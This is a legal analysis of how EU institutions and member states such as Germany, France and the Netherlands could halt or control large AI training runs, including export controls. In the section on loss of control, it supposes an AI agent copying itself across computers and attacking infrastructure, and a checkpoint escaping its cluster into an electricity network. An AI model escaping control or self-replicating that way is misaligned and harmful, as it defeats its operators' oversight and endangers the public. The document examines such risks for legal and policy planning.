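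Austria said it needed to protect secret information and guarantee supply. It added that its authorities had special legal powers to supervise this printer but could enforce security rules against other companies only through contracts. The Commission replied that Austria could hold a competition restricted to specialised and properly supervised companies.

The Court agreed with the Commission on almost all the documents. The procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells explains in *Why call it essential national interest when you mean control* that a state relying on a security exception must show that the exception is necessary. Austria had to prove that it couldn't have protected its interests within a competitive procedure. A need for secrecy wasn't enough, since other companies could also accept a duty of confidentiality. Sanchez-Graells reads the judgment as showing the Court's reluctance to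 accept an exception when the state could easily recreate its safeguards with another supplier.

The case was about exceptions in procurement law, so its test doesn't automatically apply to Article 4(2), but its reasoning is still useful. If a government tried to deny the AI Office access to a model because the training data contained secrets, a court could ask why testers with security clearance couldn't examine the model, or a version trained without the secret data.

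The Court went further into military matters in *B.K.*, a 2021 case about a non-commissioned officer in the Slovenian army. He did guard duty for seven days a month and had to stay in the barracks throughout. The army counted eight hours of each day as working time and paid him a reduced allowance for the rest. He asked for overtime pay, so the Court had to decide whether EU working-time rules applied to soldiers at all.

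According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice provides guidance* (2021), EU law must not hinder the army's essential tasks, but Article 4(2) doesn't exempt every decision about the armed forces from EU law. Work such as administration, maintenance, repair and health care isn't exempt merely because soldiers do it.

The judgment lists several exceptions, according to *CJEU Case C-742/19 / Judgment* (2021), a case record from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. The rules don't apply to guard duty during military training or an actual operation. They also don't apply if the work is too unusual for a staff rota, or if a rota would inevitably harm military operations. Finally, they don't apply during exceptional events in which full compliance would endanger measures essential to the community's life, health and safety.

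In *B.K.*, the Court looked at the particular activity, so EU law may still apply to some of what a defence ministry pays for. A model that schedules the ministry's canteen deliveries has a weaker case for exemption than one that plans air defence. But the AI Act gives armies more freedom than the working-time directive does, because it contains an express military exclusion and the directive doesn't exclude armies as a whole.

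### Secrets and weapons under Article 346

Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives governments further protection. Under Article 346(1)(a), a member state does not have to supply information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. Under Article 346(1)(b), it may take the measures it considers necessary to protect those interests in connection with the production of or trade in arms, munitions and war material, but these measures must not distort competition in products that aren't specifically military.

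Kokott points out that the rule on information isn't limited to weapons, so it could matter in a case about passports. A government could invoke the rule if the Commission asked for the weights or test results of a model trained on classified data. The right belongs to the state, so a company would need its government's support to refuse such a request.

The exception for weapons is harder to apply to AI. It covers products on a list that the Council drew up in 1958, which includes electronic equipment for military use but doesn't mention trained models. *InsTiimi*, a 2012 case, concerned a turntable that the Finnish army used for electronic-warfare measurements. The Court held that when equipment has very similar civilian uses, a military purchaser can rely on the exception only if the equipment itself was specially designed, or substantially modified, for military purposes.

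By analogy, fine-tuning a model to guide missiles might turn it into military equipment, whereas buying staff officers access to an ordinary chatbot wouldn't. Pre-training is hard to classify, because a model that predicts text from a large public collection has few specifically military characteristics, even if an army pays for it. The government could more plausibly claim the exception for the later stages, when military data and tasks shape the model.

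Even where one of these provisions applies, the government has to justify using it. The phrase "it considers" gives the government wide discretion, but the Court doesn't accept a bare statement that security is at stake.

### Who can stop Run 4

Article 2(8) already excludes the defence ministry's training in Run 4 from the AI Act, as it does the training in Run 1. The military exclusion becomes important when training ends and the company delivers the model.

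On a literal reading, delivering the model seems to count as placing it on the market, because the company is supplying a general-purpose model to a customer in the Union as part of its business. The military exclusion mentions AI systems but not models. Articles 2(6) and 2(8) mention both, so a court could conclude that the legislators left models out of the exclusion on purpose. The Act would then apply to the model inside the army's battle-planning system, even though the system itself is exempt.

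The ministry would call this absurd, and the competence rule gives it a better argument than stretching the meaning of "system". The rule applies to the whole Act, including the chapter on models, and it covers contractors. If the ministry has entrusted the company with a national-security task and the model serves that task, the Commission couldn't enforce the rules for models in a way that interfered with it. A court would probably accept this argument for a model that the company trained for the ministry alone. The court would still have to decide whether ordinary defence work always counts as national security, because the competence rule doesn't mention defence separately.

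The Act is harder to apply when the same training serves both military and commercial uses. Suppose the company pre-trains a model over 290 days, then fine-tunes one version on classified data for the army and sells another to businesses. The commercial version isn't exclusively military, so the Act applies to it on release, and the Commission would say that the shared pre-training is part of that version's lifecycle. The classified fine-tuning serves only the army and should stay outside the Act.

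If the Commission had the power to pause the shared pre-training, a pause would also delay the army's version. *B.K.* suggests that EU law would still apply even though one of the customers was an army, but that the Commission would have to avoid hindering the state's essential functions. That limit is imprecise. A two-week pause to isolate a cluster might be acceptable in peacetime but not during a war. The government would first judge how urgently it needed the model, and the Commission would find that judgment hard to disprove.

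Only the government has an obvious way to intervene in a purely military run. As a customer, the ministry can suspend the project if the contract allows it, but this may not stop the computation. If the company owns the weights and can afford the processors, it might continue training for its own purposes, and the case would then be much like Run 1. The ministry could prevent this with a contract that gives it the right to stop the training and control over the checkpoints.

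Another state could also become involved, for example if a German ministry commissioned a run in a Finnish data centre. Article 4(2) makes national security the responsibility of each member state, so Finland would not have to accept Germany's view of what was safe on Finnish territory and could consider a halt under its own law.

The Union has some influence through funding. The European Defence Fund pays for military research but excludes lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over selecting and attacking targets. Losing such a grant might end a project, but a ministry that paid for the training itself could ignore the Fund's conditions.

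### What the reserve adds in Runs 1 and 3

If a government wanted to halt Run 1, the company might object that the EU has already regulated AI. Recital 1 of the AI Act says that the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the Act authorises it. The company would rely on the word "development". The government could cite Article 2(8) in reply and, more importantly, argue that under the competence rule the Act can't take away a power over national security.

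That answer would deal with the AI Act but not with all EU law. The company could still rely on the treaty freedoms to run a business and provide services across borders. The treaties also let a government restrict these freedoms for public security, an older and wider ground, but the government must show that the threat is real and that no milder measure would work.

In Run 3, a foreign company has fewer such arguments, because companies from outside the Union generally don't enjoy the freedom to provide services within it. If the developer worked through a European subsidiary, the subsidiary would have more rights. The owner of the data centre could complain about losing its customer, but its contract is with a company outside the Union, and the freedom to provide services mainly protects trade between member states. A national court would still protect the owner's property and contracts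 under national law.

The national security reserve in Article 4(2) divides responsibility between the Union and its members, but it doesn't authorise anyone to stop a training run. Each state's own law determines which minister, regulator or police force may give an order, and to whom. If a minister relied only on Article 4(2) to send police into a data centre, the developer should win in the national courts.

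### Whether loss of control is a threat to national security

Loss of control means an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they can't reliably correct or stop it. A government might fear this in Run 1 even though the developer is an honest commercial company and no spy or terrorist is involved. Whether the government could invoke national security would depend on how a court applied the 2020 definition of that term.

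The government can point out that the definition is concerned mainly with consequences. Agents that copied themselves to other computers and attacked banks, hospitals and power stations could destabilise a country's economy and directly threaten its population, whether or not a person had intended this. The definition includes prevention, so the government wouldn't have to wait for the attack, and the Court has accepted that a threat may be foreseeable rather than present. The definition mentions terrorism only as an example, and in *B.K.* the Court also recognised exceptional events that endanger the community without requiring an enemy to have caused them.

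The company would reply that the Court was describing hostile activities. Terrorists and spies can be punished for what they do, but nobody has committed an offence by training a model that later malfunctions. Training is lawful work with many harmless results. A general fear that one run might end badly looks more like the background risk that the Court distinguished from national security. If such a fear were enough, a government could use the same reasoning against chemical plants or virus laboratories.

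The company could also point out that the EU already regulates this danger. Recital 110 of the AI Act lists problems of control among the systemic risks of general-purpose models. If every such risk were a matter of national security, the EU would have regulated something the treaty reserves to member states.

This last argument is weaker than it seems. The Czech Republic made a similar objection to a 2017 EU firearms directive, saying that the directive's real aim was public security and that the Union had no power to adopt it. The Court held that the Union may adapt internal-market legislation to protect the public interest as circumstances change, as eucrim's *CJEU Rules on Public Security Measure within EU Competence* reports. The same risk can therefore fall under both Union and national powers, with the Union regulating a dangerous product and a state remaining responsible for any immediate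 threat involving it.

The outcome would probably depend on the evidence about the particular run. The July break-in at Hugging Face was serious, but it mainly harmed one company and resembled a cybercrime more than an attack on the structure of a state. A prediction that the next model would be more capable would add little to a government's case. The case would be far stronger if a checkpoint in Run 1 had left its isolated cluster and entered an electricity company's network, and the developer could neither explain how it happened nor guarantee that it wouldn't happen again.

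Stopping the training run wouldn't recover the escaped checkpoint, so the government would also need evidence that further training would cause more such incidents or make the model harder to contain.

A government that lost the argument about national security could still defend the halt as a public security measure, which doesn't require a threat to the foundations of the state. EU law would then apply, and the halt would have to pass a stricter test of proportionality, so a short pause with clear conditions for resuming would be legally safer than an indefinite ban.

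### Calling commercial training defence work

A government may also want to protect a national company from the Commission. Suppose that in Run 2 the AI Office asks to evaluate the model on sale and demands the safety tests of recent checkpoints. The company's government could quickly sign a small defence contract with the company, classify the new training and tell the Commission that the AI Act doesn't apply.

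The model on sale would be the easiest part of the dispute. Ordinary customers use it, so nobody could call it exclusively military, and recital 24 confirms that a product with both military and civilian purposes stays under the Act. The new version is harder to classify while only the ministry has access to it. Its defence label may be accurate for months and become false only when the company releases the model commercially, after training has ended.

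A court could look beyond the contract at how the company and the ministry behave. Relevant facts would include who paid for the processors, who owned the weights, whether the company kept the right to sell the resulting model, and whether the data and tests were military. If the company's own programmers used the checkpoints to build products for businesses, the claim that the run was exclusively for defence would fail. A contract that paid for 2% of the computation and left all the commercial rights with the company would look like an attempt to avoid supervision.

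The Commission could first act against the company by rejecting the defence claim, insisting on the information and imposing a fine for refusal. The company could then challenge the decision before the General Court. This approach is practical if the company already sells a closely related model. But if the government has classified the files, the company may face criminal charges at home for obeying the Commission. That would give it a good reason to refuse and a respectable argument against a fine.

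The Commission could also sue the government for breaching EU law, but this can take years. In the Austrian case, Kokott records that the Commission sent its first formal letter in April 2011 and brought the action in April 2016. The Court ruled in March 2018, almost seven years after the letter. A competitor might be able to act sooner by asking a national court to review the award of the defence contract, or by complaining to the Commission that the payments were illegal state aid. Neither procedure would directly decide whether the training was military.

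If the government relies on Article 346, Article 348 of the same treaty lets the Commission or another member state take an alleged misuse straight to the Court of Justice, which rules in private. That privacy would make it harder for the government to argue that defending itself would reveal its secrets. But the government might avoid this procedure by relying only on Article 4(2), which Article 348 doesn't mention.

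The Court can act quickly in urgent cases. In July 2017, its vice-president ordered Poland to stop most logging in the Białowieża Forest a week after the Commission applied for interim measures. The loss of the trees would have been irreversible, and the Commission could make a similar argument about a model whose weights might escape. The Commission would need solid evidence that the defence label was false, and the government would hold most of it.

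The order would also be addressed to the government. It might require the government to withdraw its instruction to the company or let the AI Office see the files, but the company could keep training in the meantime. The Commission would then have to return to Article 93 and try to show that a pause is a mitigation measure.

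## How a member state could order a halt

Suppose a government learns on Monday that Run 1 or Run 3 is under way in a data centre on its territory and wants the computation to stop by Friday. National security may be its own responsibility, but somebody still needs a power under national law to give the order. Germany, France and the Netherlands don't appear to have a statute written for AI training, so the government would have to use laws that legislators wrote with riots, disasters, shortages or foreign trade in mind. These come closest:

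| Power | Who signs | What the authority must show | How long the order lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: general clause in state police law | Local public-order authority or police | A concrete danger to public safety | As long as the danger lasts |
| Germany: Section 6, Foreign Trade and Payments Act | Federal economics ministry, with the foreign and finance ministries' agreement | A danger to security interests in a specific case of foreign trade | Up to six months |
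| France: Article L2215-1, local government code | Prefect, who represents the state in a department | Urgency and an actual or foreseeable threat to public safety | Until the threat ends |
| Netherlands: Article 175, Municipalities Act | Mayor | Serious disorder or a disaster, or serious fear of one | As long as the emergency lasts |
| Netherlands: Goods Availability Act | Any minister | Extraordinary circumstances, or a need to prepare for them | At most one year in its first use |

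### Germany

Each of Germany's sixteen states has its own police law, with a general clause that lets the authorities take any necessary measures against a danger to public safety. Public safety includes life, health, property and the working of state institutions, so the harm an escaped model might cause would qualify.

The difficulty is proving a concrete danger, which means showing that this run is sufficiently likely to cause harm in the near future unless somebody intervenes. German courts accept a lower probability when the possible harm is greater. That helps a government that fears a catastrophe, but it still needs facts about this run, such as a checkpoint that has broken out of its test environment. If it only suspects a danger, it can normally order only what is needed to find out whether one exists. That might allow a pause of a few days while experts examine the latest checkpoint.

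The authority can address the order to the developer or to the operator of the data centre, who controls the machines. The Commission cannot address an order to the operator under the AI Act. If both the developer and the operator refuse, the authority can impose penalty payments or have the police cut off the processors.

A legal challenge normally suspends a German order. The authority can prevent this by ordering immediate enforcement and giving written reasons. The developer would then ask an administrative court to restore the suspension. In an urgent case, the court can rule within days or issue a provisional ruling within hours.

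The federal government might prefer to act itself, through foreign-trade law. Section 1 of Germany's *Foreign Trade and Payments Act* (2013) concerns trade in goods, services and capital "with foreign territories". Section 6 lets the ministry intervene in a single case, but it begins "Im Außenwirtschaftsverkehr" ("in foreign trade"), so the power needs a cross-border element. Section 6 is quoted in a paper on the Act by the research service of the German parliament, the Bundestag.

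In Run 1, the training isn't foreign trade if a German company does it in a German data centre. The company may have imported its processors or borrowed money from an American bank, and the ministry could restrict those transactions, but not the training itself. In Run 3, a foreign company is buying computing services from a German operator, so the ministry could forbid the operator to supply them. Other EU countries also count as foreign territory, so the ministry's powers would cover Run 1 too if the company rented its processors to or from somebody in France.

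The Bundestag paper also quotes the limits on such restrictions. A restriction must interfere with economic freedom as little as possible, and the ministry must lift it once the reasons for it no longer apply. The ministry may interfere with an existing contract only if leaving the contract alone would considerably endanger the restriction's purpose. A developer in the middle of a 290-day run will almost certainly have such a contract.

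In April 2022 the ministry used Section 6 to place Gazprom Germania, a German subsidiary of the Russian gas company, under a trustee's control. The case shows that the ministry can act within days and take over decisions inside a company. But the danger in that case, a foreign owner trying to dispose of a business on which Germany's gas supply depended, was much more familiar than a model in training. A legal challenge doesn't suspend such an order, although a court can.

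### France

The French prefect has the broadest of these powers. In an urgent case, if ordinary police powers no longer suffice, a prefect can requisition any goods or services and order any useful measure until the threat to public order has ended. The prefect must give reasons in the order. If the developer refuses, the prefect can carry out the measures directly, and the refusal is an offence punishable by six months in prison and a €10,000 fine.

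"Any useful measure" could plausibly include switching off a cluster. The threat can be foreseeable rather than actual, so the prefect wouldn't have to wait for an attack. The developer would probably dispute the urgency, especially if the run had been going for months without an incident.

The government can also requisition goods and services under the defence code, by decree in the French Council of Ministers, to counter a present or foreseeable threat to the protection of the population. Parliament widened this power in 2023. The state could take over the processors and stop the run by using them for something else. That would suit a government that needs computing capacity to investigate an escaped model. A court might be less willing to accept a requisition meant only to leave the machines idle. The state would owe compensation in either case.

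A developer can ask an administrative judge to protect a fundamental freedom, and the judge should rule within 48 hours. The developer must show urgency and a serious, manifestly unlawful interference with that freedom. A slower procedure requires only urgency and serious doubt about the order's legality.

France's block of TikTok in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, gives some idea of how a member state might order a halt. The prime minister ordered the block during riots there in May 2024, without a statute that clearly allowed it. Within days, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, refused to suspend the block because the applicants hadn't shown enough urgency. The government lifted the block after about two weeks.

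In April 2025 the same court held that the block had been unlawful. It accepted that a prime minister may impose such a block in exceptional circumstances, but only for as long as it takes to find and apply milder measures, and this block had no such limit. A government that halted a training run could similarly win the urgent hearing and lose the case a year later, after the pause had served its purpose. A time limit and a plan for milder measures would give it a better chance of winning at both stages.

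### The Netherlands

A Dutch mayor facing a disaster, or with serious reason to fear one, can give any order needed to limit the danger. Such an order can depart from ordinary statutes but not from the constitution. If the emergency extends beyond one municipality, the chair of the regional safety authority takes over.

Legislators had floods, explosions and riots in mind. A model that was about to disable hospitals might count as a disaster, but the mayor would have to explain why it threatened many people's lives or health and why the danger was imminent. Some of the Netherlands' largest data centres are in Hollands Kroon, a rural municipality north of Amsterdam. Its mayor would need a good deal of help from the national government to write that explanation within days.

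The Goods Availability Act of 1952 instead gives each minister powers to secure essential goods in a national emergency. Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention* reports that the Dutch government had never used the Act before the Nexperia case. On 30 September 2025, the economics minister, Vincent Karremans, applied it to Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip manufacturer based in Nijmegen. The aim was to keep Nexperia's products available in an emergency, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025).

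In a 2025 letter to parliament (*Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*), the Dutch minister of economic affairs, Karremans, said that Nexperia's chief executive had improperly moved production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company he owned. The order allowed the minister to block decisions that could harm Nexperia's production, knowledge or continuity, but it did not restrict ordinary production. Nexperia and others affected could object to the order.

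Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the Act contains no further criteria for using these powers, which seems to leave the minister considerable discretion. The Act's purpose is still an obstacle to a halt. The minister intervened at Nexperia to keep a factory working, whereas a government that fears a training run wants to stop the machines. According to Wikiwand's *Goods Availability Act*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, ministers can control the use of goods, so an order about processors is conceivable. But the minister would have to connect the order to some shortage, and a judge might find that link artificial.

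The Act would work better against a developer that was moving its processors and intellectual property out of the country, which is roughly what Karremans accused Nexperia's chief executive of doing. Model weights are less certain to count as goods, because Dutch civil law defines goods as tangible things and property rights, and a file is not obviously either.

The Enterprise Chamber, a specialised division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, can also change who controls a Dutch company. In a separate Nexperia case, about a week after the minister's order, it acted at the request of some of the company's managers. It suspended the chief executive, appointed a temporary director with a decisive vote, and put nearly all the shares under an administrator. Public prosecutors at that court can also request an inquiry into a company on public interest grounds. A temporary director could tell the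 engineers to stop a training run, but the Chamber would first need well-founded doubts about how the company was being managed. A risky research plan approved by a properly functioning board might not be enough.

The Nexperia order had serious political consequences. Karremans reported that China had placed export controls on Nexperia's Chinese sites. On 19 November, after 50 days, the minister suspended the order. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) describes the suspension as a constructive step after Chinese measures to restore the supply of chips. A government that halted Run 3 would have to expect similar pressure from the developer's home country.

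### Investment screening

If there is a foreign investor, a government can also use its powers over foreign investment. All three countries already screen foreign investments under their own laws, and the European Union's *Regulation on the Screening of Foreign Investments in the Union* (2026) sets new minimum standards. The regulation applies from 17 January 2028, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026). Until then, a 2019 regulation mainly organises how governments share information.

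Under the new regulation, foreign investors will need approval before investing in an EU company that researches or develops certain AI technologies. This includes investments they make through an EU subsidiary, but not small shareholdings that bring no influence over management. The host government decides whether to approve a deal, and the Commission and other member states can comment but can't veto the deal or force the government to stop it.

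If an investment is likely to harm security or public order, the government can approve it with conditions, prohibit it or order the parties to unwind it. It may prohibit an investment or order it unwound only if no milder measure would work. The regulation's examples of conditions include better cybersecurity, limits on access to sensitive technology, and a duty to keep certain data in the Union. Other conditions are allowed, so a government might try to add one barring the company from starting a large training run until it has secured its model weights.

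That condition would have to address a danger arising from the investment. A pause until the company had restricted access to the weights would meet this requirement if the government feared that the investor would copy them. But the danger that the model itself might escape would have little to do with the owner's nationality. Unwinding the investment wouldn't stop the run either, since the company could keep training under its previous owners if it still had the money.

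In Run 1, the company may have no foreign investor. In Run 3, the developer is foreign but may only be renting processors. A supplier or customer can sometimes gain control of an EU company through a contract, as recital 15 of the regulation recognises, but an ordinary lease of computing time wouldn't be enough. If the developer built its own data centre rather than buying an existing company, this would be a greenfield investment, which the approval requirement doesn't cover, although Paul, Weiss' *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026) notes that governments may keep or adopt wider rules.

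Screening is also slow. The initial review may take 45 days, and the authority must hear the parties before it imposes conditions on an investment or prohibits it. In exceptional circumstances, a government can decide before the other states' deadlines for comment have passed. Screening authorities must be able to review investments that didn't need approval on their own initiative for at least 15 months after completion. But the regulation excludes deals completed before it applies, so investors who buy into European laboratories in 2026 or 2027 will remain subject to the older national rules.

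### Whether the AI Act rules out a national halt

Once a government has found a national power to order a halt, it has to show that EU law allows it to use that power. The developer in Run 1 would again rely on recital 1 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which rules out national restrictions on the "development" of AI systems unless the Act authorises them. It would argue that a halt is such a restriction and that nothing in the Act authorises it.

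The developer could add that the Act was meant to prevent this kind of fragmentation, with Germany stopping a run that France would allow. The research exclusion in Article 2(8) would also help the developer if legislators adopted it to keep development free from AI-specific rules of any kind.

The government has the better argument, because a recital can't create a prohibition that no article contains. Article 1, reproduced as amended in July 2026 in EduVerse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, harmonises rules for the marketing, putting into service and use of AI systems and the marketing of general-purpose models, but doesn't list development.

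The treaties support the same conclusion. The internal market is a shared competence, so member states can legislate on it until the Union does. Under Protocol 25 to the treaties, an EU law displaces member states' powers only over the elements it governs. If Article 2(8) leaves pre-market development outside the Act, member states keep their powers over that development. A developer that has no duties under the Act because its run is outside the Act's scope can hardly claim the Act's protection for that run.

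The government could also point out that recital 1 mentions systems but not models. A court probably wouldn't give this much weight, because the Act harmonises rules for models too, and developers train models to build systems from them. The argument from scope doesn't depend on the distinction between systems and models.

Recital 9 gives the government some further support. It leaves room for national laws that limit the use of AI systems if those laws fall outside the Act's scope or pursue other legitimate aims, and it gives labour law and the protection of minors as examples. Although the recital refers to use rather than development, police law resembles those examples because it applies to every kind of danger and wasn't written to regulate AI.

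A government could lose this advantage by acting too broadly. If it required a national licence for every run above 10^26 FLOP, it would be regulating AI in general, and companies could never market the models it refused to license. The Court of Justice might find that the national rule obstructed the Act. An order against one dangerous run is easier to defend. In Run 2, the developer's position is much stronger, because the model is already on the market and the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the provider's duties. No court appears to have ruled on these questions.

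### Free movement and fundamental rights

If the AI Act doesn't settle the matter, the treaty freedoms to set up a business and provide services across borders may still apply. They generally don't if everything happens within one country. A French developer with French owners, training in a French data centre, might therefore have no claim under them, but it would have one if it rented the processors from a German operator.

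A halt restricts these freedoms, so the government must justify it, usually on grounds of public policy or public security. The Court requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, a test that recital 10 of the screening regulation repeats. In *Xella Magyarország* (2023), Hungary had stopped a foreign-owned company from buying a quarry, arguing that the country needed secure supplies of gravel, sand and clay. The Court held that the risk to those supplies wasn't serious enough. An AI agent that could disable power stations would be a serious enough threat if the government could show that the danger was real.

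The German general clause has passed the Court's test at least once. In 1994, the authorities in Bonn used it to stop a company called Omega from running a laser game in which players pretended to kill each other. Omega's equipment came from a British supplier, so the case concerned the freedom to provide services. In 2004 the Court upheld the ban as a protection of human dignity, even though other member states allowed such games. A local authority can thus use a broadly worded police power against a new technology even if other member states do not share its concerns.

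Bonn had an easier task because anyone could see what happened in the game, whereas a government that halts a training run is acting on a prediction. The government would have to show that the halt was suitable, that milder measures such as isolating the cluster wouldn't work, and that it treated similar dangers consistently. It would struggle to defend halting Run 3, for instance, if it were subsidising a domestic company that was taking the same risks.

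The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research, the freedom to conduct a business, and property. It binds member states only when they act within the scope of EU law, including when they restrict a treaty freedom. A limit on these rights must have a basis in law, leave their essence intact, and be proportionate. A temporary halt interferes with the use of property but doesn't take it away. The government would need much stronger reasons to seize the processors or delete the weights, and would probably have to pay compensation.

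A law must give people some idea of when the state may act, and the developer could argue that the broad powers in France ("any useful measure") and the Netherlands (an Act without criteria) don't. In 2000, in a case brought by the Church of Scientology, the Court rejected a French rule that required approval for any foreign investment that might threaten public policy or security, because investors couldn't tell when it applied. Courts are more tolerant of broad wording in emergency laws, since nobody can list every emergency in advance. Careful reasons in the order would also help the state defend it.

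Where the Charter doesn't apply, national constitutions do, and they may limit the state more strictly. Germany's Basic Law protects the freedom of science without any express limit, so only another constitutional value, such as human life, can justify restricting it. A commercial laboratory could claim this freedom for research, though a court would look at how much of the run was research rather than product development.

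### When a government must notify Brussels first

A government that wanted a general rule instead of a single order, such as a temporary ban on all training above a certain size, would have to consider Directive 2015/1535. Under the directive, member states must send the Commission their draft technical rules on products and online services and wait three months before adopting them. The wait can be longer if the Commission or another member state objects in detail, and can reach a year or more if the Commission plans EU legislation on the subject.

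The directive may not cover a ban on training, because a company that trains a model for itself isn't providing a service to anyone. But renting out processors over the internet is a service the directive covers, so a government would probably have to give notice of a rule forbidding data centres to rent them out for large training runs. A government could also treat the model as a product and the ban as a rule against making it, although the directive was written mainly for industrial goods.

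A government can skip the three months if serious and unforeseeable circumstances affecting public health or safety force it to legislate at once. For rules on services, the circumstances can also concern public policy. The escape of an AI agent the night before might qualify. A general worry about fast progress in AI probably wouldn't, because governments have had years to foresee it.

Since its *CIA Security* judgment of 1996, the Court has held that national courts may not apply a technical rule that the government should have notified but didn't. A developer fined under an unnotified ban could therefore escape the fine even if its run was dangerous.

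An order to one developer avoids this problem, since the directive covers general rules. EU law on electronic commerce gives governments another reason to prefer individual orders. If the data-centre operator is established in another member state, a government can restrict its online services only case by case, as the Court confirmed in *Google Ireland* (2023). The government must normally tell the Commission and ask the operator's home state to act before it imposes a restriction, but in urgent cases it can do this afterwards.

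### Secret evidence and moving the run

A government may know about a dangerous run only from its intelligence services, or from a foreign ally that doesn't want to reveal its source. In Germany, an administrative court can base its judgment only on evidence that both sides have had a chance to answer. If the government withholds the evidence, it may be unable to prove the danger. EU law is somewhat more flexible, but when Britain refused to admit a man on security grounds, the Court of Justice held in *ZZ* (2013) that he must at least be told the essence of the case against him. A government that expects to defend a halt would therefore benefit from obtaining evidence it can disclose, such as data-centre logs or a test of the checkpoint.

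Even a lawful order may fail because the developer continues training elsewhere. To resume a run, a developer needs the weights and other data on the state of the run, which together take up about 14 bytes per parameter in a common setup. For a model with a trillion parameters, that is 14 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in a little over three hours. Finding another 100,000 processors would take much longer, so it is fairly easy to keep a large pre-training run in place, but not two weeks of fine-tuning on a smaller cluster.

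Technology export licences are mostly required for transfers out of the Union, so moving a training run from Germany to Finland usually wouldn't need one. German police have no authority in Finland, and a German finding of danger doesn't bind Finnish officials. The Finnish government would have to start again under Finnish law, with its own evidence and courts.

The German authority could forbid the company, as well as the data centre, to continue the run anywhere. It could enforce this with penalty payments against a company that has its seat and money in Germany, but it could do little to enforce it against a foreign developer or a Finnish subsidiary that already had the weights. Moving abroad would also give the company in Run 1 the cross-border element it needs to rely on the treaty freedoms. The government could forbid the company to take the weights out of the country, but EU rules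 allow a state to require non-personal data to stay on its territory only for reasons of public security.

The best time to deal with relocation is before the first order. A government could warn the governments of other countries where the developer has processors and agree with them to issue orders on the same morning, though each additional government makes a leak more likely. It could also order the data-centre operator to preserve the checkpoints and block outgoing transfers the moment training stops.

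If a court lifts the order, the run resumes. The state may have to pay for the delay if the order was unlawful. Renting 100,000 processors costs €4.8 million a day at the price used earlier, so two idle weeks would cost about €67 million, before any claim for lost business. A finance minister and the prefect or mayor who had to sign the order would probably consider that expense.

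## Export controls under the Dual-Use Regulation

A developer can send its model's weights out of the EU within hours, so a government that stops a training run also needs some control over what leaves its territory. *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2021), usually called the Dual-Use Regulation, requires exporters to have a licence to send many dual-use items out of the EU. Dual-use items are goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses.

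Only the Union may legislate on trade with the rest of the world, so a member state may restrict exports only where EU law allows it. In *Werner* (1995), a case about a furnace that a German company wanted to sell to Libya, the Court of Justice held that this rule also applies to dual-use goods. It added that public security includes external security, so a government may consider how an export would affect its foreign relations.

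EU law sets out when exporters need a licence, while national authorities grant, refuse, suspend and revoke licences. The *Information Note* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union lists these authorities. Germany has the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA), the Netherlands relies on its foreign ministry and customs service, and Belgium has a separate authority for each of its three regions. Refusals are fairly rare. In 2024, member states authorised dual-use exports worth €77.6 billion and blocked 487 transactions, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026).

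### When an exporter needs a licence

| Article | What it covers | When the exporter or provider needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Items in Annex I, the EU's common list | For every export from the EU |
| 4 | Unlisted items | If the authority says they may be meant for weapons of mass destruction, for a military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as parts for military equipment that left the EU illegally |
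| 8 | Technical assistance related to listed items | If the authority says the items may be meant for one of the uses in Article 4 |
| 9 | Unlisted items that a member state chooses to control | If that state requires one for reasons of public security or human rights |
| 10 | Items on another member state's published list | If the exporter's own authority says their use may threaten public security or human rights |
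| 11 | Transfers between member states | Always for the most sensitive items; for others, only if the state requires one and the items are known to be on their way out of the Union |

Article 4 usually applies only if the authority has warned the exporter. An exporter who knows of a use covered by the article must report it, and a member state may also require a licence if the exporter has grounds to suspect such a use. Sixteen states have adopted this requirement at least in part, according to the Official Journal of the European Union, but Germany, France and the Netherlands haven't.

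The uses in Article 4 are narrow. A military use means, for example, building the item into listed military equipment, so a model that guides a missile would qualify more easily than one that helps an army plan its budget. A commercial model that might escape its developer's control doesn't fit any of the uses. Article 9 is more promising for a government concerned about such a model, because it requires only a reason of public security.

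Each member state sets its own penalties, which can be harsher for individuals than anything in the AI Act. The maximum prison sentence for an illegal export is five years in Belgium and ten in Bulgaria. In Germany, a company may have to pay up to €40 million if its managers commit an export offence, and an attempt can also be punished.

### Why training in the EU isn't an export

Article 2 of the Dual-Use Regulation defines export as sending something out of the Union's customs territory, which broadly covers the member states. For software and technology, this includes transmitting them electronically to a destination outside that territory or making them available electronically to people there.

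In Run 1, nothing leaves the customs territory, so there is no export to license, however large the training run is. Even if the processors were listed in Annex I, their owner would need a licence to export them, not to use them. The same is true of the new training in Run 2.

Work around a training run can still involve exports. The company in Run 1 might need a licence to send processors to a data centre outside the Union, or to email listed software to a partner there. Describing controlled technology over the phone to a colleague outside the Union also counts as an export.

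A face-to-face conversation in Europe isn't an export, but it can be technical assistance if the listener lives outside the Union and is only visiting. Technical assistance includes "training", meaning teaching people. It needs a licence only if it relates to controlled items and the authority has linked those items to one of the uses in Article 4. Information in the public domain and basic scientific research are exempt. A visiting engineer can therefore normally be taught how to run reinforcement learning without a licence.

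### Whether the lists cover AI chips and model weights

Annex I covers some of the hardware used for AI. It has long included computers above a certain speed, measured mainly in 64-bit arithmetic, the high-precision kind used in scientific simulations. The threshold in recent versions is 70 "weighted teraflops". A server with eight processors, each able to do 30 trillion such operations a second, would need an export licence because it scores 0.9 × 8 × 30 = 216, where 0.9 is the weighting for processors of this type.

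However, AI training mostly uses shorter, less precise numbers. Manufacturers can make processors that are excellent for training but slow at 64-bit arithmetic, so a server full of them stays below the threshold.

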